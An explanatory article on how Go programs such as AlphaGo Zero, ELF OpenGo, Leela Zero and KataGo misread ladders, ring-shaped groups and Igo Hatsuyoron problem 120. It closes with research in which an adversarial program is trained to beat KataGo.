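 8  . . . . . . . O X X O . . . . . . . .
 7  . . . . . . O X X O . . . . . . . . .
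 6  . . . . . O X X O . . . . . . . . . .
 5  . . X O O X X O . . . . . . . . . . .
 4  . . X X O X O . . . . . . . . . . . .
 3  . . . O X O . . . . . . . . . . . . .
 2  . . . X X O . . . . . . . . . . . . .
 1  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
    A   C   E   G   J   L   N   P   R   T
```

White is chasing the black stone at F4. The chase starts with White 1 at G4, Black 2 at F5, White 3 at F6, Black 4 at G5, White 5 at H5 and Black 6 at G6. The front of the black group now looks as it did after Black 2, but one point further right and one point higher. Every four moves after that shift it another point right and another point up.

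A person who understands these moves doesn't need to read the rest, because the chase repeats until it meets another stone or the edge. White only has to attack from the correct side each time. If White 3 were at G5 instead of F6, Black would extend to F6 and have three liberties. The upper right is empty here, so White captures 27 stones with move 53 at T18.

Now suppose Black already has a stone at the starred point, Q16. Black 42 at *a* connects to it, and the group has four liberties instead of two. White can no longer capture the group, and the 21 stones White added during the chase lie in small pieces that Black can attack two at a time. Whether White 1 is a good move or a disaster depends only on a stone twelve points away that takes effect 41 moves later.

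The location of that stone matters too. A black stone at Q17 would also save the group, because it would leave a white stone at Q16 short of liberties, but one at Q18 would not. In a simple ladder, a stone ahead of the chase helps the fleeing side only if it lies on one of six neighbouring diagonals. In MikeKyle's forum thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, the Go writer John Fairbairn calls this the "rule of six" and says people use it instead of reading out most ladders.

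A program like AlphaGo Zero has no rule for reading ladders unless its network learns one. Its search evaluates the positions at move 4 and move 40 of a ladder separately, as if they were unrelated. Unless the policy network gives a high prior to the correct move for both sides at every step, the value network has to evaluate the ladder after only a few moves, based on stones on opposite sides of the board. It must also produce opposite evaluations for two boards that differ only in whether a stone is at Q17 or Q18.

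The search must also read the same ladder again in every variation where it arises, because a result found in one branch of the tree does not carry over to the others. A person reads the ladder once and checks it again only after a move near its path.

### AlphaGo Zero and ELF OpenGo learned ladders late

AlphaGo Zero received only the current and recent positions of the stones as input, whereas the 2016 AlphaGo was also given the results of ladders. AlphaGo Zero therefore had to learn ladders from its own games. Silver and colleagues report that it discovered life and death, ko, capturing races and endgame technique for itself, but they were surprised that it understood ladders only "much later in training". Its games showed the basics of life and death, influence and territory after 19 hours of a three-day run. The paper gives no time for ladders and describes no test of them, so it is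 unclear whether AlphaGo Zero had learned them by hour 36, when it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol.

The ELF OpenGo team tested how well its main network handled ladders. Tian and colleagues had entered an early model, the one that beat the professionals, on a server where Go programs play each other. From its games there, they collected 100 that contained ladders and took from each the position in which the ladder was decided. Rotating and reflecting each position gave eight versions, or 800 positions in all. They then measured how often successive versions of the main network chose a move in these positions that was a mistake because of the ladder. The positions came from games in which a ladder mattered, so the result does not show how often ELF would make such mistakes in an ordinary game.

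The error rate fluctuated widely during training and never reached zero. It was also sensitive to the *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step changes the network. The team trained for 500,000 steps at a rate of 0.01, another 500,000 at 0.001 and a final 500,000 at 0.0001. Ladder play generally improved while the rate stayed fixed, got worse after a cut and then recovered. The paper does not explain why it got worse. But the test positions never changed, so the ladders were the same length before and after each cut, and distance alone can't account for the errors.

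Raising visits per move from 1,600 to 6,400 generally reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Following a ladder takes far fewer than 6,400 visits, so when the program still got one wrong, the search must have spent most of its visits on other lines of play or relied on bad evaluations partway along the ladder. Tian and colleagues suspected that networks built from small filters are poorly suited to ladders and memorize specific situations instead of learning a general rule.

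ELF also made ladder errors that a beginner would avoid, even while winning 20–0 against professionals. Tian and colleagues plotted the model's predicted value, from −1 to +1, after every move of eight of those games. The value dropped suddenly in several places, which they attributed to weaknesses, such as ladders, that the humans exploited. The professionals gained the advantage in these positions but could not hold it.

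One of these ladders came up in the fourth published game. After Facebook released a second network, a British amateur tested the position with both, as Uberdude (2019) describes in *Elf OpenGo paper released*. The first network favoured running with stones that the opponent could capture in a ladder. The second rejected this after a few thousand visits, though it briefly ranked the losing move first early in the search. Uberdude thought that with about 1,600 visits, the number ELF used in training, the program might still play the move if the search stopped at an unlucky moment.

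### Leela Zero: seven networks, two ladders

Leela Zero also had trouble with ladders. In January 2018, forum member Uberdude posted a link in *Leela Zero Stuck* to an online game in which a human had caught the program in a ladder. Another member suggested that both sides in self-play had the same blind spot, so neither punished the other's mistakes.

Around the time of Leela Zero's 157th network, the player Uberdude observed that Leela Zero tended to treat ladders as working even when they were broken, while ELF tended to make the opposite mistake. This fits the error in the professional game, where ELF's first network tried to run from a working ladder.

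Forum member moha offered an explanation in MikeKyle's thread. A network that cannot predict a ladder's result can still do fairly well by treating ladders as dangerous and avoiding them, or by giving every ladder a high prior and letting the search determine which ones work. With the second approach, the search checks ladders properly when they start at or near the current position, but a ladder ten moves into a variation receives only a few visits, too few to test the program's assumption about it.

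Moha also described a quirk of Leela Zero's training that may have encouraged the assumption that ladders work. The project tested each new network in a match against the previous one and abandoned the match if early results were one-sided enough. Games decided by a ladder tended to end quickly, so they had more influence. Moha recalled that Leela Zero's preference for ladders swung back and forth for a while, possibly depending on whether the latest network had encountered more ladders that succeeded or more that failed.

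The most detailed community test is *How LZ reads out ladders*, by xela, a strong Australian amateur. Xela modified Leela Zero to record its search and ran seven of its networks, from different stages of the project, on two positions. Both start with the corner in the diagram above, before White 1. In one, White has stones in the upper right, and G4 starts a ladder that works. In the other, Black has stones at Q16 and R17, so the ladder fails and G4 is a mistake. Xela tested each position before and after G4, which gave 28 tests with 2,000 visits each.

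The networks have different numbers of *blocks*. Each block has two layers of filters, so information can travel at most two points per block. The table shows the results with White to play.

| Network | Blocks | Prior for G4, ladder works | Prior for G4, ladder broken | Visits to G4, ladder broken | Move chosen, ladder broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | 239 | C3 |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | 494 | C3 |
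| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | 494 | C6 |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | 1,852 | G4 (mistake) |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | 1,983 | G4 (mistake) |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | 1,943 | G4 (mistake) |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | 4 | H3 |

The first six networks gave G4 nearly the same prior whether or not the ladder worked, and the 15- and 20-block networks gave it a slightly higher prior when it was a mistake. Only the 40-block network distinguished the two positions before any search. It was also the only network to find H3, which xela considered probably the best move.

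For the smallest networks, this is partly because the black stone at Q16 is twelve points from G4, too far away to affect the prior that a five-block network assigns to G4. Ten blocks are enough to carry information across the whole board, so the 10-, 15- and 20-block networks could have used the stone in judging G4, but they had not learned to.

Surprisingly, the small networks still avoided the mistake. Network 57 gave G4 a high prior, but its search read the ladder and preferred C3 after a little over 500 visits. Network 116 was stronger overall but made the mistake because its search was more selective. It ranked an attempt to escape as Black's third most likely reply to G4, with a prior of 6%, and the search gave that reply only 34 visits. The search followed the ladder for 21 moves, about halfway to the black stone. At that point the value network gave White a 79% chance of winning,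 and the search abandoned the line as hopeless for Black.

Xela's tests also include an extreme case of a value network misjudging a lost position. In the position where the ladder works, the search with network 91 followed the chase almost to its end, until White could capture the black group of more than twenty stones with a single move. The value network still gave Black a 69% chance of winning. The estimate fell to 17% after four visits, and once White's capturing move was on the board, the value network gave White 100%. The capture was only one move away, so distance can't explain this error. Once a program can handle ladders at all, it rarely plays a losing one to the end in self-play, so such positions are probably rare in training.

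Extra visits did not always help. Network 45 had trained on about 1.5 million self-play games and could challenge strong amateurs, but it misplayed even the working ladder. Its search often attacked from the wrong side and let the black stone escape. When Xela let it run for a million visits, the search still ranked C3 first, with 967,909 visits to C3 and 13,831 to G4.

Larger networks needed less search to reject Black's escape after White had started the working ladder at G4. Black should leave the F4 stone and play elsewhere, but network 45 tried to escape. The other networks with up to ten blocks searched the whole ladder before rejecting the escape, and the 15- and 20-block networks searched only a few steps. None of the 40-block network's 2,000 visits went to the escape.

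Ignoring the escape saves visits as long as the ladder works, but another forum member, Dave Sigaty, found a position in which ignoring it was a mistake. Sigaty used a slightly later network, number 266, and started from the working ladder after White's G4. Black then played P15, a point on the ladder's path, which let the black stone at F4 escape. White should have dealt with this at once, but Leela Zero still chose a local answer at Q14 after 1.3 million visits. Only three of the visits that followed Q14 tried Black's escape. When Sigaty played the escape on the board, White's win estimate after search fell within 2,000 visits. A 15-block KataGo network handled the same position correctly in 252 visits.

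The mechanism was the same as in the previous section's example of a move with a prior of one in ten thousand. The network had learned that running from this kind of ladder is almost always bad, so the search did not check whether the last move had changed that. The search found the answer quickly once the escape was on the board.

Xela's test covers only two positions, and both ladders run from the lower left to the upper right. Uberdude pointed out that the 40-block network might have learned only that such a ladder favours Black when Black holds the upper right corner. He suggested testing this by moving the black stones one point at a time until they no longer broke the ladder. Xela agreed that more positions were needed.

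The test also cannot separate the effect of network depth from the effect of training, because the larger networks came later in the project and had learned from more games. However, xela published the full log, and anyone can verify by hand that the ladder is broken. The test is therefore good evidence that particular networks misjudged particular ladders, but weak evidence that 40 blocks solve the problem in general.

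### How the 40-block network detects a distant stone

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Haoxing Du, 2023) gives stronger evidence about how Leela Zero's 40-block network handles ladders without search. Du built 50 pairs of boards, each with a ladder under way and the attacker to move. The two boards in a pair differed only in whether the fleeing side had a stone in the ladder's path. The policy network gave the move that continued the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without that stone and 3.4% with it. This confirms, on many more positions, xela's finding that the network can take the distant stone into account without search.

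Du then looked for the part of the network responsible, using a method called *activation patching*. The researcher runs the network on the board without the stone but replaces some of its internal values with those from the board that has it. If the probability of the ladder move falls as though the stone were there, the replaced values carry the information about it. Du measured the effect on the logarithm of the probability:

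effect = (log p_patched − log p_without) / (log p_with − log p_without)

An effect of 0% means that the replacement changed nothing, and 100% means that it had the same effect as adding the stone.

At each block, the network stores 256 *channels*, each a grid with one number per point of the board. Replacing one channel in the first five blocks (1,805 numbers in total) had an effect of 79.9%, which, using the averages above, lowers the probability of the ladder move from about 40% to about 6%. The next most important channel had an effect of only 15.7%. The network therefore detects the stone early and records it mostly in one channel. On Du's example board, information needs at least four blocks to travel from the distant stone to the ladder, and the network's judgment appears almost as soon as the information can arrive.

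Du's result casts doubt on xela's suspicion that the 20-block network failed because it was too shallow. If the 40-block network does most of its ladder computation in its first five blocks, a 20-block network is deep enough to do the same. The 20-block network may have had too little training to learn the mechanism, or its channels may have been taken up by other features.

The mechanism differs somewhat from the general rule that a person uses. The channel responds to the distant stone in almost the same way whether or not there is a ladder on the board, so some other part of the network must detect the ladder. The channel also covers only one direction, and Leela Zero had to learn a separate mechanism for each of the four, whereas a person who can read a ladder toward the upper right can also read one toward the lower left.

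Du also found that the network was much worse at judging ladders when the part already on the board was unusually short or long. The 50 pairs exclude such ladders. When more of a ladder is already on the board, fewer moves remain until its result, so the long ones should be easier if distance were the main problem. Du attributes the errors to rarity. Good players almost never play a ladder out, because the side that would lose it stops at once, so the network has seen few long ones. Du gives no figures for these cases, but the errors on long ladders are some of the best evidence that a ladder's rarity in training can matter more than the number of moves left.

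### KataGo receives the answer as an input

David Wu took a more direct approach with KataGo. A conventional program reads the ladders in each position, and KataGo's network receives the results along with the stones. This program can be simple and fast because a ladder involves few options at each step. It only needs to consider attacking moves that leave the group one liberty and replies that try to get the group out of danger, continuing until the group is captured or has too many liberties for the ladder to work.

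KataGo's main input consists of 18 grids with a yes-or-no value for every point. Wu lists these among them:

| Grids | What they mark |
|---|---|
| 3 | Stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder: now, one turn ago and two turns ago |
| 1 | Points where a move would catch enemy stones in a ladder |
| 3 | Stones whose group has exactly one, two or three liberties |
| 2 | Areas that are safe for either player even if that player passes every turn |

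The remaining grids show the stones, the recent moves, the extent of the board and any points where the ko rule forbids a move. KataGo still learns from self-play what a ladder is worth and when to start one, but it no longer has to work out from the stones whether the ladder succeeds.

These inputs also help with ladders deep in the search, because the network receives them for every position it evaluates. If a ladder first arises ten moves into a variation, the network receives its result even if the search visits that position only once. This may be why KataGo needed so few visits in Sigaty's position. Black's stone at P15 broke the ladder, which immediately changed the input for the stone at F4.

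Wu measured the benefit of KataGo's Go-specific knowledge, but not that of the ladder inputs alone. In one of the two-day training runs, Wu removed the ladder, liberty and safe-area inputs together, along with another input about scoring and two small adjustments that shorten the end of the game. The reduced version reached 1,168 Elo and the full version 1,329, a gap at which the full version should win about 72% of games between them. The reduced version needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength. The ladder inputs probably account for some of this difference, but the test doesn't show how much. It also measures overall strength, not how many ladders each version misread.

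KataGo's input grid of capturable stones helps only when those stones are on the board and already short of liberties. It does not show that a sequence starting now will produce a ladder six moves later, so the search still has to reach that position. It also covers only chases in which every attacking move threatens immediate capture. The liberty grids stop at three, so they do not distinguish a group with four liberties from one with twenty, and they do not help KataGo count the liberties of the ring-shaped groups it misjudges.

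The inputs also show whether a ladder works, but not whether it is worth playing. A player can place a stone that both breaks a ladder and threatens something else, then gain from whichever threat the opponent leaves unanswered. More rarely, chasing stones along a broken ladder is worthwhile because the forcing moves kill a different group on the far side of the board. Lee Sedol won a well-known game this way in 2003. A network whose inputs mark the ladder as broken is likely to give the chase a low prior, and the search may then miss the winning move.

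### A ladder that newer KataGo networks misread

*KataGo Ladder Blindness*, posted by sunshower in December 2021, shows a position in which KataGo misread a ladder despite its ladder inputs. Sunshower had found the position about six months earlier, in a game between KataGo and Leela Zero. KataGo, playing Black, chose a sequence that depended on catching white stones in a ladder a few moves later. The ladder did not work, and KataGo did not detect this until it was too late. Sunshower waited before posting to see whether further training would fix the error, but the highest-rated 40-block network of the time still recommended the losing move after more than 500,000 visits.

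An older KataGo network, the last from the training run that ended before volunteers began contributing games, had no trouble with the position. Both networks had 40 blocks and faced a ladder of the same length, so something in the later training had made KataGo worse at this position while it was getting stronger overall. ELF OpenGo's ladder play had also deteriorated at times during training, but it recovered, whereas KataGo's error had lasted for about half a year.

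Wu replied that White had a deep tactic for breaking the ladder and that KataGo was reading it incorrectly, which he called "not exactly a blind spot, just some misreading". The error fits the limits of KataGo's inputs, since the ladder was not yet on the board and its result depended on more than a stone in its path. Wu said he would see whether the position could be useful for training.

Sunshower asked whether continued training might create new blind spots. The position sunshower posted shows that a later network can lose an ability that an earlier one had, and that half a million visits may not make up for it. One position can't show how often this happens, especially one posted because KataGo had failed on it.

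### Changing the network's design instead

If networks built from small filters find ladders hard because the relevant stones are so far apart, a design that connects distant points directly should do better. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. (KataGo's developer is a different Wu.) The team replaced some of the usual blocks with *Transformer* blocks, which compare every point of the board with every other point. Information about a distant stone can then reach the start of a ladder in one step.

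Researchers trained two ten-block networks on the same million games between strong human players. One network used only the usual blocks, while the other included three Transformer blocks among its ten. The researchers also collected about 1.65 million ladder positions from human games, in half of which the chased stones could escape. They then froze each network, added a small output to it, and trained only that output to predict whether the stones would escape. The new output could succeed only if the network's internal values already contained information about the ladder's result.

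On 166,500 new positions, the usual design predicted correctly 59.15% of the time, and the one with Transformer blocks 80.01%. Always giving the same answer would score 50%. Ju and colleagues counted uncertain answers as wrong, which makes the test slightly harsher. They also examined which points one Transformer block compared in a position where three black stones could escape by connecting to a stone at the other end of a ladder. The block gave high weight to both the three stones and the distant one.

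These figures don't show how often KataGo misreads ladders, because the networks were much smaller than those of the strongest programs and learned from human games instead of self-play, and the ladder test involved no search. But the comparison holds constant both the rarity of ladders in training and the number of moves before a ladder's result, which usually vary together, since both networks learned from the same games and faced the same test positions. The gain of about 21 percentage points must therefore come from the design of the network. Size probably doesn't explain it, since in the versions Ju and colleagues built for a 9×9 board, the best mixed network had fewer parameters than the standard one (6.0 million against 7.1 million). The mixed network still failed on a fifth of the ladders, although its Transformer blocks directly connected any two points on the board.

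## Igo Hatsuyoron problem 120: training a program on one position

Problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, combines a distant outcome with shapes that almost never occur in games, unlike a ladder, which repeats one simple step in a shape every strong player knows. Go players often call it the hardest problem ever composed. In 2019 David Wu trained KataGo on this one problem for a week. Because he didn't change the design of its network, the run is a fairly direct test of whether rarity or distance had caused the program's errors.

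Inoue Dosetsu Inseki, who headed one of Japan's Go schools, compiled the 183 problems to train the school's best students. The school kept them secret, according to Igo Hatsuyôron 120, a website by the German amateur Thomas Redecker. Problem 120 was unknown to the public until 1982, when the professional Fujisawa Hideyuki published it from a newly found old copy. The solution he published with it had taken a study group about 1,000 hours. Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *Re-Evaluation by Amateurs* (2015) reports that this solution and several later ones overlooked White's best reply at a critical moment. Another German amateur, Joachim Meinhardt, found that reply after years of work. Meinhardt, Redecker and a British amateur, Harry Fearnley, did much of the later analysis. In their best line before Wu's experiment, Black won by three points.

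### A chain that neither side can afford to capture or save

The diagram shows the board after 93 moves of the amateurs' solution, with White to play. X and # are black stones, and O and @ are white. The letters again mark every second column.

```
19  . . . . . . . . . . . . X . . . O X .
18  . . . . . . . X O O . X O X O . . O .
17  . . . . . X . O . . . X O . . O O . .
16  . X O . . . . . . O . X . O O X . . .
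15  . . X X X X O O O . O X X . X X O O .
14  . X . O O O # # # O . . X . X O . O .
13  O O O O . X O O # # O O . O X . . X .
12  O X . X . X . O O # O . . . X X X X X
11  O X . X . . . O # # O . X X X X O O O
10  X O O . . X . O # O O X X O O O O X .
 9  X X . O X . . O # O . X O O O . X X X
 8  X . . O X . . O # O . X O O X X X O O
 7  X X O * X . . O # O . X O O O X X X O
 6  X O O X O X . O # O . X X O O O X O O
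 5  X O X . . X . O # O X . O X X X O O O
 4  O X X . X . . O # O O O O X @ X O O X
 3  O . . . O X . O # # # # # a @ X X O X
 2  O . X . . . X O O O O O O X @ X . O X
 1  . X . . . . . O . . . . O X X X . O .
    A   C   E   G   J   L   N   P   R   T
```

The twenty stones marked # form one chain with a single liberty at *a*, where White can capture them at any time. But Black then plays N3 and takes back four white stones, which endangers White's other stones on the right. In *About Hanezeki*, Redecker (2015) counts 29 stones on White's side of this exchange and 20 on Black's, so White does not profit from the capture by itself.

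Black can also play at *a*, which captures the three stones marked @ and connects the chain to the black stones in the corner. White answers at P3, in the middle of the space those stones left, so Black has only one eye there. Black would still come out ahead if the chain had two more liberties elsewhere, so Black keeps extending it across the board and White keeps closing it in. This is a *hanezeki*, a very rare kind of *seki*, which is a standoff that neither side can safely resolve. The chain is already five stones long at move 37 and is still on the board after move 126 in the lines Redecker published in 2019.

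The outcome of the standoff depends on stones outside it. Black's large group in the upper right cannot make two eyes. White's group on the left edge will not have two either, because Black is about to complete a lump of nine stones inside it, and capturing them gives White only one eye. The two groups are therefore in a capturing race, although they lie on opposite sides of the board. If Black falls a move behind, the upper right group dies and Black loses by a wide margin. White can also end the race by capturing the chain, which saves the group on the left but lets Black's upper right group live too. The winner then depends on how many points of territory each side has gained.

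A move that looks good locally can therefore lose the game. For example, Black can make an eye in the upper right at R14, but this uses up liberties that Black needs in the race with the group on the far left. Wu estimates that some early choices take effect up to 100 moves later.

### What the ordinary programs played

In September 2019 Redecker tested Leela Zero and KataGo on an analysis website and posted the results under the name Cassandra in *AI & Igo Hatsuyoron 120*. He stepped through the amateurs' solution, and at most moves he let the search run until one candidate had thousands of visits and the others only hundreds. The programs handled the opening moves in the lower right well, including a sequence that Fujisawa's group had taken a long time to find. The programs began making serious mistakes once the long chain started to grow.

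| Move | Program | Program's choice | Amateurs' move |
|---|---|---|---|
| White 44 | KataGo | J7 | H6 |
| Black 47 | KataGo | R2 | J9 |
| Black 57 | Leela Zero | O3 | K13 |
| Black 71 | Both | R14 | S13 |
| Black 79 | Leela Zero | R1 | F13 |
| Black 79 | KataGo | E14 | F13 |

KataGo blocked the chain's path too early, at move 44. Leela Zero took three stones at O3 (*a* in the diagram) and gave up the standoff. Three of the other choices, R1, R2 and R14, make a group safe or capture stones locally when the move is needed in the main race. In *AI & Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, Redecker concluded that neither program had recognized the race between the upper right and the left. He added that no human or machine could learn from the moves inside the standoff without also counting the liberties of the two groups outside it.

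At move 79 Leela Zero's win estimate for Black after search was above 65%, and KataGo's was about 15%. At least one must have been badly wrong, but the figures do not show which. Both programs gave White the usual 7.5 extra points, while the problem gives none. If Black is three points ahead on the board, White wins under the programs' rules, so KataGo's low estimate could have been correct even if it misjudged the position. Bill Spight, an experienced player who replied to Redecker, suspected that the extra points also explained some of the missed moves, since a program's win estimates differ little between moves when it is losing anyway. Redecker thought this unlikely because most of the mistakes lost far more than 7.5 points. The moves are therefore better evidence of the programs' weakness than the estimates are.

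In other positions Leela Zero hardly distinguished between moves. At move 60 it gave nineteen candidates across the board estimates between 43.0% and 43.5%. Wu later said in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that an ordinary program is "basically hopeless" on the problem. In normal games a big chain with one liberty is effectively captured, and a network trained on such games evaluates this one the same way.

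### A week of self-play from one problem

Wu saw no obvious reason the usual training method would fail if the games came from the problem itself. He describes the training run in *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street. The run started from KataGo's strongest network, which was about as strong as ELF OpenGo, and lasted a week on 28 GPUs.

About 30% of the games were ordinary ones from an empty board, to keep KataGo good at normal play. The other 70% started from the problem. Wu had first split the games equally, but games from the problem are shorter because the board is already partly full, so they supplied less than half of the training positions.

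One in six of the problem games began from the original position. The rest began from later positions, which Wu took from human analyses and from some of KataGo's own preferred lines. Redecker's website supplied more than 18,000 of these positions. Wu included them because he wanted KataGo to be able to judge the human solutions, and because he was not sure it would learn the problem at all from the original position alone.

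Wu made the probability of choosing one of these positions fall exponentially with its move number, so that each move number came up about equally often. Lines of play branch, so there are more positions at later moves. If the collection held ten positions at move 20 and a thousand at move 120, choosing uniformly would start games at move 120 a hundred times as often as at move 20, and most games would begin with almost nothing left to decide.

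Wu also varied *komi*, the points White receives, from game to game. Solving the problem requires finding the best possible score, but a player who starts three points ahead can waste two of them and still win. Wu therefore set komi in each starting position to KataGo's current estimate of the fair value, plus a small random amount, so that a mistake of one or two points could change the winner.

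KataGo received no human moves or evaluations with the positions. The positions still gave it some indirect help, since it might never have reached a position eighty moves into a human line by itself.

### What the specialized network found

Wu and Redecker tracked the network's preferred moves during the week. Their account is anecdotal, because the problem has far too many variations to check systematically. According to Igo Hatsuyōron 120 (2019), KataGo learned how the standoff worked in the first day or two and soon stopped making the errors seen in Redecker's tests. It took longer to learn about the nine-stone lump on the left. In the last two days or so, it came to strongly recommend S13, a clumsy-looking move that Redecker had found and that changes the result by only a few points.

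Midway through the week, KataGo wrongly evaluated a complicated ko fight, more than fifty moves into the problem, as a large win for Black. Wu explained in a reply to Cassandra's *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120* (2019) that White then stopped entering the standoff. White chose other moves within the first ten instead, and often lost by five to ten points. As a result, fewer games could correct the misjudgment. KataGo eventually found the white move that refutes the ko. The games that started from later positions probably helped, because they kept producing the fight even when White avoided it in games played from the beginning.

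By the end, KataGo agreed with most of the surprising moves that humans had found, and its evaluation responded to a difference of a single liberty in the main fights. It also found apparent errors in some human side variations. Redecker says that none of these corrections affected the outcome, but three new moves for White in the main line did.

The first is White 94 at D7, marked with a star in the diagram. Redecker calculated that without it, Black would win by five points if White captured the chain and by three if White fought the race to the end, so White would fight. With D7, Black wins by only one point either way. The move works only at move 94. Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *New Story Line 2022* (2022) recounts that the amateurs had once tried it earlier and later in the sequence, where it fails, and had dropped it.

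The second is another ugly move, White 120 at E13. It appears to lose a move in the race, but it threatens a weakness in Black's position, and Black has to use a move to repair it. This gains White one more point and makes the game a draw. The third, an aggressive cut in the upper left corner, gains another point, so White wins by one point under Japanese scoring. KataGo was using Chinese scoring, which makes the margin two points.

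In some lines, the network's estimate differed greatly from the result of playing the moves out. In others, the network needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on the apparently correct move. A KataGo release note warns users not to trust the predicted score on this problem and advises them to vary komi and watch the win estimate instead. Chinese scoring also hid some differences between lines. Redecker's *KataGo's Bad-Shape Move in the Left Centre* (2022) describes two lines that the 2019 network treated as equal but that differ under Japanese scoring.

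### Later networks and the unproved result

Karl Defontaines, known on the forum as Friday9i, trained a larger network on the problem for eleven months with two consumer graphics cards. His *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120* describes how Redecker looked for positions that each new version misjudged, and how KataGo then played training games from those positions until Redecker found new weaknesses. The resulting main line, from February 2022, has 205 moves, and White wins by one point. KataGo settled on this line in less than four months, and seven more months of training did not change it, even though Defontaines took steps to make the program explore alternatives. *Igo Hatsuyôron 120* still cautions that everyone may have overlooked a crucial move.

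Redecker has since trained his own networks. *The Non-Main-Semeai Solutions* (2026) reports that they reached the same result as Defontaines's network, and that some lines avoiding the main race seem to lead to it too. Redecker used games against Defontaines's network to find his own network's mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independently trained networks would be.

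The starting score is slightly uncertain. The board has 71 white stones and 70 black ones with Black to move, so either White moved first or White had already captured a black stone. Such a capture would make the margin two points. A transcription of the oldest surviving copy mentions one, according to Redecker's posts in *The most difficult problem ever. Igo Hatsuyoron 120* (2024). For most problems that copy also gives the intended result, but for this one it gives only "Black first".

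### Rarity, distance and the choice of starting positions

Redecker's website lists three obstacles for an ordinary program: its network is poorly suited to large capturing races, it has probably never seen a similar position, and, as with ladders, it cannot apply what it finds in one variation to the next. Wu's training addressed only the lack of similar positions, and KataGo's play improved enormously. The network's design and the number of moves to the outcome were unchanged, so neither had made the earlier errors unavoidable.

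In *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, Spight offered a different explanation, that programs are weak in capturing races because they cannot count liberties as people do. The specialized network's response to single liberties shows that training can make up for much of this weakness, at least in one set of races, but not that the network learned to count. Nobody reported testing it on a different hanezeki, so it may have learned this problem's races without learning a general rule. Since December 2022, KataGo's main training has included positions with ring-shaped groups, a related remedy for a whole class of shapes.

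Wu's training run made the position common, and many of its games also started late in the problem, close to the outcome. The network could learn from these later positions, where the result is easier to discover, and use that knowledge to judge earlier ones. Wu left open how well a program would do if it trained only from the original position, at the full distance from the result in every game, and whether it would explore enough to avoid getting stuck. He ran the training only once, without a comparison run.

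The specialized network's accuracy is also unknown, because measuring its error rate would require a proven solution, which exists for some smaller composed problems but not for this one. The network's agreement with human analysis partly supports its accuracy, but many of its training positions came from that analysis, and its three new moves overturned the human result.

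## KataGo and the ring-shaped group

Problem 120 is a composed position, but KataGo's best-known weakness can decide games that start from an empty board. KataGo sometimes builds a large group that forms a ring around a few enemy stones. It rates such a *cyclic group* as safe even when the opponent has surrounded it and is about to capture it. In 2022 researchers found a way to cause this mistake in almost every game.

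The diagram shows a small invented example, with X for Black and O for White. White's outer stones are safe.

```
8  O O O O O O O . .
7  O X X X X X O O .
6  O X O O O X a O .
5  O X O . O X b O .
4  O X c O O X O O .
3  O X X X X X O . .
2  O O O O O O O . .
   B C D E F G H J K
```

Black's ring has sixteen stones and three liberties, at *a*, *b* and *c*. The seven white stones inside it have two liberties, at *c* and E5. If Black moves first, Black plays *c*, White plays *a*, and Black captures the seven stones by playing E5, which gives the ring enough room for two eyes. If Black first plays somewhere else, White plays *a*. If Black then plays *c*, White captures the whole ring by playing *b*.

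The rings that KataGo loses are usually larger and have more complicated surroundings, but a person can often save them in the same way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that in several later versions of the trap, a human would simply capture the stones inside the ring, which have few liberties.

### An opponent that learns only to beat KataGo

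Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, called the *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo. The training resembles self-play, but the adversary's opponent in every game is a copy of KataGo that never learns. The adversary learns only from positions in which it is to move, since learning from KataGo's moves would teach it to imitate KataGo.

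In self-play, a program's tree search predicts the opponent's replies with the program's own policy network, which makes sense because the opponent is a copy of the program. The adversary's tree search instead takes those replies from KataGo's policy network, so it can find moves that are bad against correct play but work against KataGo. The researchers had to run KataGo's network on many positions, but they did not use its parameters.

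The adversary started as a random network, which would have lost every game to a strong version of KataGo. The researchers therefore trained it first against an early, weak version and switched to a stronger one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. KataGo's additional training targets, such as the final owner of each point, helped the adversary learn even from games it lost. Once the adversary could beat the strongest version playing without search, the researchers gradually raised KataGo's search to 131,072 visits per move.

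The first adversary to come out of this process won by a separate trick, getting KataGo to pass at a moment when ending the game meant losing it, so the researchers barred KataGo from passing early and trained again. The second adversary learned to capture rings. It also worked against ordinary KataGo without the restriction on passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
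|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary won all 1,048 games against the restricted version playing without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games against the same version using 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo needs about 128 visits per move to play better than any human. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

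The last two rows are based on few games. A result of 36 wins in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 84%, so the drop from 82% to 72% could be chance. To finish the games in a reasonable time, the researchers also ran KataGo's search in 1,024 parallel threads at ten million visits, which makes it somewhat weaker than it would be with the same number of visits in one thread. But the decline from 97% is too large to dismiss as chance, and it shows that more search helps KataGo.

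The adversary used 600 visits and a six-block network, while KataGo's network had 40 blocks. Giving the adversary more visits did not help and may have hurt, so it was not winning by reading further ahead than KataGo.

The researchers estimated that training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later put KataGo's total higher, which lowers the share to about 10%. The adversary played about 1 million training games to KataGo's 57 million, but many of the adversary's games took a lot of computation because KataGo was searching so much.

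### A program that beats KataGo and loses to beginners

Tony Wang, one of the lead authors and a novice at Go, played the adversary twice and won both games, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. The team also let the public play the adversary on the Go server KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

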